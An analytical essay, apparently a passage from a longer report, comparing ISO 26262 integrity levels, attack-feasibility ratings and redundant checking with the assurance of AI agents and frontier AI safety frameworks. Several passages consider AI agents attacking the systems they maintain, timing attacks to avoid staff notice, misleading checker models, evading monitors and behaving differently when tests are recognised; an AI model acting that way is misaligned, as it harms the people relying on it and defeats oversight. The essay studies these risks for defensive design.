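A feasibility rating can become outdated even if the vehicle stays the same. Exposure changes slowly because driving habits do, but the expertise and time an attack needs depend on what attackers have available. Breier and Hou point out that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. They recommend rating how feasible an attack step is for someone who can copy a known attack, and reviewing the rating when researchers publish an attack on the same family of components.

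An AI model can have the same effect as a published procedure. Suppose a model lets a proficient person do the expert's part in the three-week example and finish within a week. The expertise score falls from 6 to 3 and the time score from 4 to 1, so the total drops from 18 to 12. Feasibility rises from medium to high, and the risk value rises from 3 to 4.

When AI halves the time an attack takes, the rating may change sharply or stay the same. If AI shortens six weeks of work to three, the total drops by 13 points and the rating in the example rises from very low to medium. If it shortens five months to ten weeks, the rating doesn't change. A company that looked only at ratings would miss the second improvement until a better model cut the work to less than a month.

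Watching for published attacks would not be enough either, because a new general-purpose model may make thousands of attacks easier without anyone publishing one on a particular car or hospital database. Companies would need to reopen their ratings when a substantially more capable model comes out, and to assume that the attacker can use it. Restricting access to the strongest models delays attackers somewhat, but Wisakanto and colleagues warn that closed models have been only slightly ahead of openly available ones, so dangerous abilities could soon spread.

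Analysts can use the same points to measure how much a model contributes to an attack. In the example, the attack scores 18 without the model and 12 with it. The developer is responsible for the difference, just as ISO lets engineers count only the extra injuries caused by an airbag's failure to inflate. But the difference is not a probability, and it matters more near a cut-off than in the middle of a class.

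### When the agent is the attacker

The points reflect which resources are scarce for human attackers. Experts are hard to find and months of their time are expensive, so both score highly. Most of these resources may not be scarce for an AI agent that maintains a hospital's records.

Time is the clearest case. Suppose an attack requires 100 days of work by one agent. If the work divides perfectly, 100 copies can finish it in a day, and the time score falls from 17 to 0. Most work doesn't divide perfectly, but even if a fifth of it has to be done in sequence, the copies need only about 21 days, and the score falls to 4. A single agent that works ten times as fast as a person gets a similar reduction.

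Expertise means much less as a rating if one model has expert knowledge of several fields, because a single agent then counts as "multiple experts". The agent may also gain knowledge of the target without extra effort, since it may have to read confidential documentation to do its job. An agent that works on the database all day has an unlimited window of opportunity, and if it understands its surroundings, it can also tell when staff are least likely to notice an attack.

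The hospital can still control access and tools. But if time, expertise and knowledge all score 0, window and equipment can add at most 19 points. Feasibility is then at least medium, and the risk value for a severe impact is at least 4. To get below 4, the hospital must withhold information that the agent needs or remove the path, as an offline backup does. A difficult window alone adds 10 points, so an otherwise easy attack would still have high feasibility.

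The five factors also give little weight to the chance of getting caught, which affects only the window of opportunity. *Risk Assessment Graphs* describes a German method that lowers feasibility by one level if the attacker must be on site, because of the risk of discovery. An AI version would need a similar reduction for monitoring, with evidence that the monitor works against an agent that knows about it.

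### Ability and inclination

Attack feasibility solves the problem of strategic timing, but it leaves out whether anyone wants to attack. Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018) say in *Autonomous Vehicle* that the likelihood of an attack depends mainly on the adversaries' capabilities and their interest in investing resources. The five factors cover only capabilities, so a willing attacker and an unwilling one with the same capabilities get the same rating, as they do under worst-case controllability ratings.

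Leaving out inclination is reasonable when there are many possible attackers. If a million people could attack a system and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, the expected number of attempts is ten, and the chance that nobody tries is about 1 in 22,000. The defender may as well assume that someone will try, and ask how hard the attack would be. The same reasoning applies to misuse of a popular AI model.

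The assumption that an attacker exists does not hold in the same way for a million copies of one agent as for a million separate people, because the copies all have the same training. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training gave the model a harmful aim. Then either all the copies have it or none do, and there is a 99% chance that none do. A feasibility rating treats the 1% chance as a certainty. The copies resemble a million separate people only if the harmful behaviour depends on the task, since different copies work on different tasks.

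Assuming the worst is still defensible while nobody can reliably measure an agent's inclination. The off-switch game identifies conditions under which an agent would choose to defer to people, but a developer would have to show that a real agent meets them. Breier and Hou's rule for hardware would suit this problem. A component gets no credit for resisting an attack until the required evidence exists, and a description of its countermeasures does not count as evidence. By the same rule, a developer's account of training an agent to be honest would earn no credit. Test results for the deployed version could earn credit, but only towards the required level of rigor, and only if the agent had not recognised the tests.

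A feasibility rating also requires a description of the attacker. Breier and Hou use five profiles, including the owner, a workshop and an analyst who buys an identical part to study. Wisakanto and colleagues note that fine-tuning and new releases can change how a model makes decisions, so a profile of an AI agent does not stay valid for long. The agent may also find an attack path that the raters did not list.

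Such gaps do more damage in an attack analysis than in a hazard analysis. If engineers overlook one of ten equally common driving situations, they miss about a tenth of the occasions on which a random fault could cause harm. But a capable attacker will use the one attack path they overlooked, even if they blocked the other nine.

### Joining safety and security analysis

An AI agent can both make mistakes and act against people's intentions, so one analysis for both would be convenient. The simplest version would replace E1 to E4 in the ASIL table with the four feasibility classes, but adding feasibility to severity and controllability would give a level without a clear basis. The table works because each step in exposure stands for roughly a factor of ten in probability. *Risk Assessment Graphs* deliberately avoids the word "probability" for feasibility because nobody can calculate it as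 one, and a high rating might mean ten attacks a year or none.

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues review two other combinations. One adds the ISO 26262 controllability rating to a joint analysis of threats and hazards, and the other combines threat analysis with a standard method for studying component failures. They find that these joint models lack concrete demonstrations. A third proposal adds factors for the robustness of an AI perception system and for countermeasures, which complicates the calculation. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues keep security separate from safety in their own method. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have also remained separate despite efforts to integrate them.

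Engineers who rate exposure and attack feasibility separately still need to act on both. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which researchers deliberately caused faults in microcontrollers certified to ASIL D. These chips run the same calculation on two processor cores to catch random errors, but this did not make them resistant to an attacker. For an AI agent, the sensible course is to rate exposure for ordinary mistakes and attack feasibility for deliberate harm, then meet the stricter of the resulting requirements.

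## Splitting a requirement over redundant parts that may fail together

A level D requirement is expensive to meet, so ISO 26262 allows engineers to split it between two parts that back each other up, and to build each part to a lower level, provided the two are unlikely to fail together. This is called *ASIL decomposition*. AI developers who use one model to check another rely on the same idea.

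### How one D becomes two Bs

The standard permits these splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | B(D) + B(D), C(D) + A(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the level before the split. Engineers develop a B(D) part to level B, but they must still integrate the two parts and verify the result to level D. The numerical targets for random hardware failures also stay the same, so the split only reduces the work needed to guard against systematic faults, such as software bugs.

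*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* (Azevedo, Parker and colleagues) describes the rule as addition. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the levels assigned to the redundant parts must add up to at least the original level.

Adding works here for the same reason as in the rating table. Suppose, for illustration, that an A part fails once in 10 demands, a B part once in 100, a C part once in 1,000 and a D part once in 10,000. Two independent B parts both fail on the same demand once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands, which matches a single D part. A C part and an A part give the same result. A QM part adds nothing, so its partner has to meet level D alone.

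Azevedo and colleagues applied the rule to an electric car that brakes each wheel with both a motor and a friction brake. They assigned a D to the hazard that the car doesn't brake when the driver presses the pedal. The electronic pedal has two outputs, and this hazard arises only if both are lost, so the outputs can share the D. On the team's rough cost scale, an A costs 10, a B 20, a C 40 and a D 50. Splitting the D into two Bs therefore costs 40, while either of the other splits costs 50. One failure elsewhere in the system could prevent braking by itself, so it keeps the full D.

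### What the two parts may not share

Redundant parts can be built to lower levels only if they are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. A company that splits a D requirement and then can't show independence has to build both parts to level D.

Failures are dependent if they have a common cause or if one triggers the other. In the airbag example, two accelerometers guard against inflation without a crash. If they share a power supply, one voltage spike could make both report a collision. A failure could also spread if one firing circuit overheated and damaged the other.

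The volume of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) that contains the splitting rules also covers the *dependent failure analysis* that they require. In this analysis, engineers check parts meant to back each other up for anything that connects them, such as shared wiring, sensors, chip types, locations or specifications. They then remove the connection, protect against it or show that it can't make both parts fail at once.

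A small overlap can undo most of the benefit. If two independent channels each fail once in 10,000 demands, they fail together once in 100 million. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The probability that both fail is

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often as under independence. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. A third channel would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too. Making every channel ten times as reliable would make joint failures only ten times rarer, not a hundred times, if the shared proportion stayed at 10%.

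On the illustrative scale, the same overlap makes two B parts together equivalent to one C part. Each B part fails once in 100 demands, and both fail together about once in 1,000, instead of the once in 10,000 expected if they failed independently.

ISO's analysis concerns the parts of one vehicle, but a common cause can also affect a whole fleet. If 1,000 driverless cars each need a remote operator's help for two minutes in every ten hours, three or four operators are busy at any moment on average, so a staff of ten seems enough. But if a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 300 cars ask for help at once, ten operators need an hour to answer them all, and the waiting cars may block junctions. A test of one car's fallback would not reveal this problem, because the fallback works until many cars need it at the same time.

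### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Redundancy works well against wear because two identical pumps rarely wear out at the same time, but two copies of a program fail on the same inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the success of redundant hardware doesn't carry over directly to software. In the 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification and the system follows the majority of the versions' outputs.

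*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

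The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

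About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

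Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore made failures roughly 50 times rarer, but it would have made them nearly 2,000 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of those inputs. Program 20 would therefore have been useless as a backup for program 8, even though each succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. Program 24 failed 260 times but never on the same input as any program from Virginia. Knowing where the programs were written and how often each one failed would not have been enough for a buyer to decide which pair to choose.

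The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application, but some supporters of N-version programming still criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, and accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

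Better testing can't easily justify assuming independence for very reliable systems. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands, testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify independence at such levels, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

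### The same test with AI programmers

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by AI coding agents from the original specification. The agents ran in five different tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. The table combines the counts that Shape of Code gives for both experiments:

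| Accepted programs | Inputs with joint failures, if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| 13 by AI agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| 18 by AI agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| 17 by AI agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs failed together less often than the students' programs. But in two of the three languages, they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with 10 times for the students' programs. The nearly identical totals suggest that programs in all three languages failed on largely the same inputs. If so, changing the language did little to make the programs diverse.

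Shape of Code notes that the AI-written programs had much lower error rates than the students' programs, but so did human-written programs in later studies. The lower rates are therefore not good evidence that AI agents write more reliable code than professionals. The experiment does show that using several AI tools does not make failures independent. All the programs had the same specification, so separating its effect from the models' effect would take a different experiment.

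### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

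These percentages apply only when both models are wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. Suppose an agent and a checker each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If they err independently and choose wrong answers at random, they give the same wrong answer to 0.33% of questions. But suppose the checker also gets 40% of the agent's missed questions wrong, because the same questions are hard for both, and chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They then give the same wrong answer to 2.4% of questions, about seven times as many.

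Using a different supplier helped only a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Goel and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a similarity measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each answer.

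If the trend continues, replacing both the agent and its checker with better models could lead each to make fewer errors but increase the share of errors they have in common. The data come from multiple-choice questions and older models, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's agents.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

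### Where the overlap comes from

A dependent failure analysis for two AI models could start from the same kinds of connection as in a car:

| Connection in a car | Counterpart for two AI models |
|---|---|
| One power supply | One data centre or cloud account |
| One sensor feeding both parts | One set of documents, or the agent's own summary |
| The same type of chip | The same base model |
| The same mistaken specification | The same training data or instructions |
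| One part damages the other | Text written by the agent misleads the checker |

Two models trained on the same data can learn the same falsehood. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong dose of a drug, models from competing companies may both learn it. Models adapted from the same base model are more closely connected. Developers often adapt one large model for several purposes, and a weakness from the original training can survive in every version, as could a harmful aim. Running one model twice with different prompts gives even less protection, since both runs use the same weights. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single model's outputs stayed similar despite changes to the prompts and sampling settings.

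Copying is harder to detect, because the original model and the copy might have different names, owners and architectures. A developer can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, and the new model may learn the mistakes along with the knowledge. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them and did not establish the cause. A hospital that bought one as an agent and the other as a checker would have had almost no protection against the errors they shared, and could not have predicted this from the company names.

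### A thousand parts at level A

Decomposition lowers the level of parts that back each other up. For other parts, the standard uses *inheritance*, which gives each part the level of the goal it serves. Warg and colleagues object that this rule doesn't account for the number of parts. In theory, engineers could divide a level A goal among thousands of software elements, give each an A and still claim level A for the whole.

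Suppose any one of 1,000 elements could violate the goal, and each does so at the rate allowed for the whole system. Together they would violate it about 1,000 times too often. If each level stands for a factor of ten, every element would need to be three levels better, D instead of A.

Warg and colleagues don't think ISO intended this loophole. The standard assumes that only limited complexity contributes to any one goal. That may be true of most traditional car functions, but it is doubtful for automated driving and even more doubtful for an AI agent that may take thousands of steps in one task, any of which could delete the wrong file.

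The rules can also be too strict. Suppose three sensing systems each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. Warg and colleagues argue that such systems might each rate only QM, yet together reach a high level of integrity. Under ISO's addition they get no credit, because QM counts as zero. Warg and colleagues propose calculating with frequencies instead, as in their risk norm. That would close the loophole for long chains of parts, but the credit for weak redundant parts would depend entirely on their independence. If 10% of the misses had a cause common to all three systems, such as fog, they would all miss about one pedestrian in 1,000.

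### When one model checks another

Suppose a hospital's AI agent removes duplicate patient records, and a second model must approve each deletion. The hospital has a level D requirement that no deletion may destroy a record someone still needs. To claim a B(D) + B(D) split, the hospital would have to show that either model could prevent such a deletion if the other failed.

If the checker reads only the agent's summary, a false summary makes both parts fail. The checker has to read the original records, and the database has to block any deletion the checker has not approved. The hospital also needs a safe response when the agent and the checker disagree, which is to keep the record. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement in a Swedish railway system, where two separately written programs turned the signals red when their results differed.

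The evidence of diversity should come from cases where the agent was wrong. A checker that is right 99% of the time overall may still miss half of the agent's mistakes. On the illustrative scale, where a B part fails once in 100 demands, the checker must miss no more than one in 100 of the agent's errors. As with drivers, catching 299 errors without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence. If the agent errs once in 100 deletions, collecting 299 errors takes about 30,000 deletions, and people have to establish the right answer in each case. Planting artificial errors would be quicker, but they would have to resemble the agent's own.

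Even 299 catches could mislead if most of the errors were easy to catch. The hospital would need separate results for each important type of error, such as confusing twins who share a birthday or patients who share a name. It would also have to test the actual pair of models, as the overlap between programs 8 and 20 shows, and repeat the test whenever either changed. Carlucci and colleagues warn that everyday variation in how an organisation works can gradually erode the independence of its safeguards. For instance, a hospital might switch the checker to the agent's base model to save money without reconsidering how it had split the requirement.

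All of this concerns ordinary mistakes. An agent trying to destroy records could look for a deletion that the checker would wrongly approve, so the hospital would need to show more than that the models rarely make the same accidental errors.

The D(D) + QM(D) split is more convincing. Conventional software could move every deleted record to an archive that neither model can change, and the hospital could develop that software to level D. The two AI models would then count as QM. They could still prevent many mistakes, but the safety argument would not depend on how different they are from each other. The hospital would have to show that the archive works and that the agent can't alter it, which is easier than showing that two language models share no important weakness.

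## What an integrity level requires, and what frontier AI frameworks require

If the hospital develops its archive software to level D, ISO 26262 specifies which methods its engineers should use, how rarely the hardware may fail and who has to check the work. Frontier AI developers have tiers too, but reaching a tier determines much less in advance about what they have to do.

### What changes from A to D

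Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. For each level, its tables grade a method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o). These entries come from the 2018 edition:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through of the work with colleagues | ++ | + | o | o |
| Formal inspection by reviewers | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Tests that cover every branch of the program | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
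| Tests that cover every condition within each decision | + | + | + | ++ |
| Fault injection into a unit of software | + | + | + | ++ |
| Mathematical proof of correctness | o | o | + | + |

In fault injection, engineers corrupt a value in the running program to test whether the software can handle the error. To cover every branch, tests must make each decision in the program come out both true and false. The stricter criterion also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. If a decision depends on ten conditions, two tests can cover both branches, but the stricter criterion requires at least eleven.

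"Highly recommended" does not mean compulsory. A company may use another method if it explains why that method meets the same requirement.

For hardware, ISO sets numerical targets:

| Target | A | B (recommended) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous random failures per hour, below | None | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Share of faults that cannot cause harm alone, at least | None | 90% | 97% | 99% |
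| Share of remaining faults that do not stay hidden, at least | None | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Suppose the parts of a brake controller fail 500 times per billion hours in total. If 99% of those failures are harmless or trigger a safety mechanism that works, five dangerous failures per billion hours remain, which is within the level D limit of ten. At 97%, fifteen remain, which is low enough for level C but too many for D. (This ignores harm that takes two faults at once.)

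Higher levels also require more independent reviewers. At C, the functional safety assessor must come from a different team and have a different direct superior. At D, the assessor must come from a different department or organisation and be independent of the developers in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

The review of the hazard ratings needs this strongest form of independence at every level, including QM. Otherwise, a team could avoid outside scrutiny by rating its own hazard QM.

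### Following the methods is not the same as reaching the target

The hardware targets do not apply to software, because wear does not cause bugs. Other industries take a similar position. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* quotes a US military standard under which the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", and an aviation standard that rejects treating software errors like random hardware failures.

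An integrity level is a target, and following the methods assigned to it does not show that the product has reached it. Engineers may still assume that software developed with level D methods must fail less than once in 100 million hours, an inference Redmill (2000) criticised in *Safety Integrity Levels*. McDermid and Pumfrey (2001), in *Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?*, also questioned the link between prescribed methods and failure rates, and pointed out that standards disagree about which methods to prescribe.

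The criticism applies to the tables above. The ASIL table implies that moving from C to D should make dangerous failures about ten times rarer. For that move, Part 6 upgrades fault injection and a few other methods from recommended to highly recommended. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has shown that together they reduce failures tenfold.

Testing cannot fill the gap for very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained why in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose testers start with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watch it run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

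P = t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify only an even chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. To be 99% sure that one car's software will last 8,000 hours of driving, testers would need 792,000 hours without a failure. For an even chance that the software in a million such cars will all last that long, they would need eight billion hours.

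Stronger conclusions require other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers built the program, but Redmill, McDermid and Pumfrey question the value of that knowledge.

Showing with 95% confidence that software meets the level D hardware target would take about 300 million hours without a failure, according to the formula in ISO 21448's annex. A thousand cars running day and night would need about 34 years to reach that total. Strictly speaking, fixing a bug creates a new program, so the count restarts.

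AI developers can accumulate operating hours much faster than carmakers. A million copies of a model would run for 300 million hours in less than two weeks. But most of those hours would come after release, and somebody would have to recognise every failure, which can be harder than noticing a car crash. A hospital may not discover for months that an AI agent deleted the wrong record. The hours also provide little evidence about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

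### Where the tables stop working

ISO's software methods rely on people having written the program. An inspector can read a brake controller's code and ask why a line is there, but nobody can read a neural network's billions of learned numbers that way.

Coverage is therefore much less informative for a language model. A handful of inputs might exercise every branch of the code that runs the model, yet it could still give a dangerous answer to the next question. Fault injection can still show what happens if memory errors corrupt some of the model's weights, but not whether the uncorrupted weights encode a bad aim.

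ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend its guidance to AI in road vehicles. It adds tasks that the software tables lack, such as setting safety requirements for training data and managing the data throughout the system's life. Developers also have to build an assurance argument, connecting their evidence to the claim that the AI component is safe enough, and monitor the component in use. These tasks suit learned components better than code coverage does, but how much evidence is enough is still a matter of judgement. The third edition of ISO 26262 is still in draft, so the 2018 tables are still current.

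In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), Andrew Lohn compared the error rates of AI at the time with the failure rates associated with integrity levels. The best image classifiers got more than one image in 100 wrong. A classifier that processed ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach even the lowest aviation level, one failure in 1,000 hours. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because a car takes many images of the same pedestrian and can still respond correctly if it misclassifies one.

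Lohn's more lasting argument concerned inputs unlike the training data. Developers usually test a model on examples drawn from the same collection as its training data, so the measured error rate applies only to familiar inputs. Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring and darkening, at ten strengths each, and tested five neural networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually. Lohn concluded that "brittle" was the wrong word for the networks, which were not reliable enough on familiar images but still classified some unfamiliar ones correctly.

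Lohn suggested a new kind of integrity level with a separate target for each degree of unfamiliarity, from inputs similar to the training data to inputs very different from it. Testers would also have to estimate how often each degree occurs. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 familiar inputs and one in 20 unfamiliar ones. If only 1% of real inputs are unfamiliar, it fails on about six in 10,000 overall, six times the rate measured in ordinary testing.

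The experiment used networks that are long out of date, but the arithmetic still holds. The arithmetic is harder to apply to a frontier model because testers can increase blur step by step, but nobody has an agreed measure of how far a new hospital task is from everything the model has learned.

Lohn also considered treating AI as an operator and licensing it like a driver or pilot, with exams and supervised hours. Testing every human driver in depth would be too expensive, but drivers differ, so one person's bad habit does not affect the whole fleet. Developers can afford to test an AI model thoroughly, but any flaw they miss is in every copy. Lohn judged that software standards were the better fit for the near term.

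### Tiers for capabilities

Frontier AI developers have written their own safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts twelve companies with one, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reached version 2 in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also has risk tiers. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

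| Scheme | What triggers a tier | What follows | Who judges | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A rated hazard | Graded methods, hardware targets, independent review | The company, with independent reviewers | ISO's members, by ballot |
| Anthropic | Mostly a capability | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting a trust |
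| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before deployment (High) or during development (Critical) | Management, advised by an internal group | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Security measures and a safety case | An internal governance body | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code | Tiers that each company defines, mainly by capability | Measures that the company sets out | The company, under the EU's AI Office | The company, giving reasons |

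Carmakers start with what could happen to people if a particular system failed in a particular situation, while AI companies mostly start with what a model can do. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. More generally, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a capability as High if it can amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it can open new ones.

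A capability threshold is easier to apply to a general-purpose model because the developer does not have to list every use. But it ignores how the model is deployed, so an agent that suggests appointment times is in the same tier as an agent with administrator access to a hospital's servers if both run on the same model. A weaker model that falls below every threshold could still delete every patient record if it had that access.

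One of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to a hazardous event because it combines a capability with a setting. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. But it covers only sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, so sabotaging a hospital's files would probably not count.

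### Requirements written after the model arrives

ISO fixes the required work before engineers build the system, whereas OpenAI had to decide much of it after a model had reached the top tier. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

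Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

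The tier helped bring about these demanding measures, but a security incident involving the company Hugging Face also contributed, so the episode does not show what the tier would have achieved alone. OpenAI was also still defining its stronger security requirements as it implemented them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on version 2, had objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and had not specified a level of assurance for its safeguards. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework.

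Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more like ISO's tables, defining AI Safety Levels with specific lists of controls. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

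These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if its competitors do not. Its own plans are more modest, though some are specific. Once AI dramatically accelerates AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats. It also wants its own testers to be better at defeating its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

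An argument can be more informative than a checklist, but its strength may be unclear. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means 5% and the second 60%, there is a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not prevent the harm. If they mean 1% and 80%, the chance is 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, but the resulting chances differ by a factor of ten, a whole step on the ASIL scale.

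### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Measuring a capability can involve considerable judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. If models would normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a factor of 81. Anthropic has to estimate what progress would have been without AI, and it may count acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

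In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. The August report then put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that had seen the unredacted report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

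On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. As Zinner points out, readers cannot check the forecasts behind this decision. Carmakers' ratings are also subjective, as the split between QM and C in Khastgir's workshop showed, but carmakers rate hazards using classes that someone else defined.

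ISO's and Anthropic's rules for review differ less than one might expect. A reviewer from another department of the same company can meet ISO's strictest independence requirement. Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company if a report covers models above the research threshold and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on changes to the policy, can also request an outside review of any report. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. That officer also oversees the policy's implementation and proposes changes to it. ISO would not let a level D assessor combine these roles.

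Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026, while ISO 26262 has had two editions since 2011. Frequent revision is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, but it also lets a developer change a threshold it is about to cross. The July 2026 revision ruled out one reading that would have made the research threshold easier to reach. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, so this revision did not let it avoid the threshold.

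The bigger change came in February with version 3.0, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better to admit constraints than to retain commitments the company would not honour. Both can be right, but Anthropic was able to change its own requirements, which a car supplier that found level D too expensive could not do under ISO 26262.

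The EU Code limits this freedom a little by requiring companies to define measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and to give the AI Office access to their frameworks. Companies still choose where the tiers begin, so two companies can assign the same model to different tiers.

### Integrity levels for AI hazards

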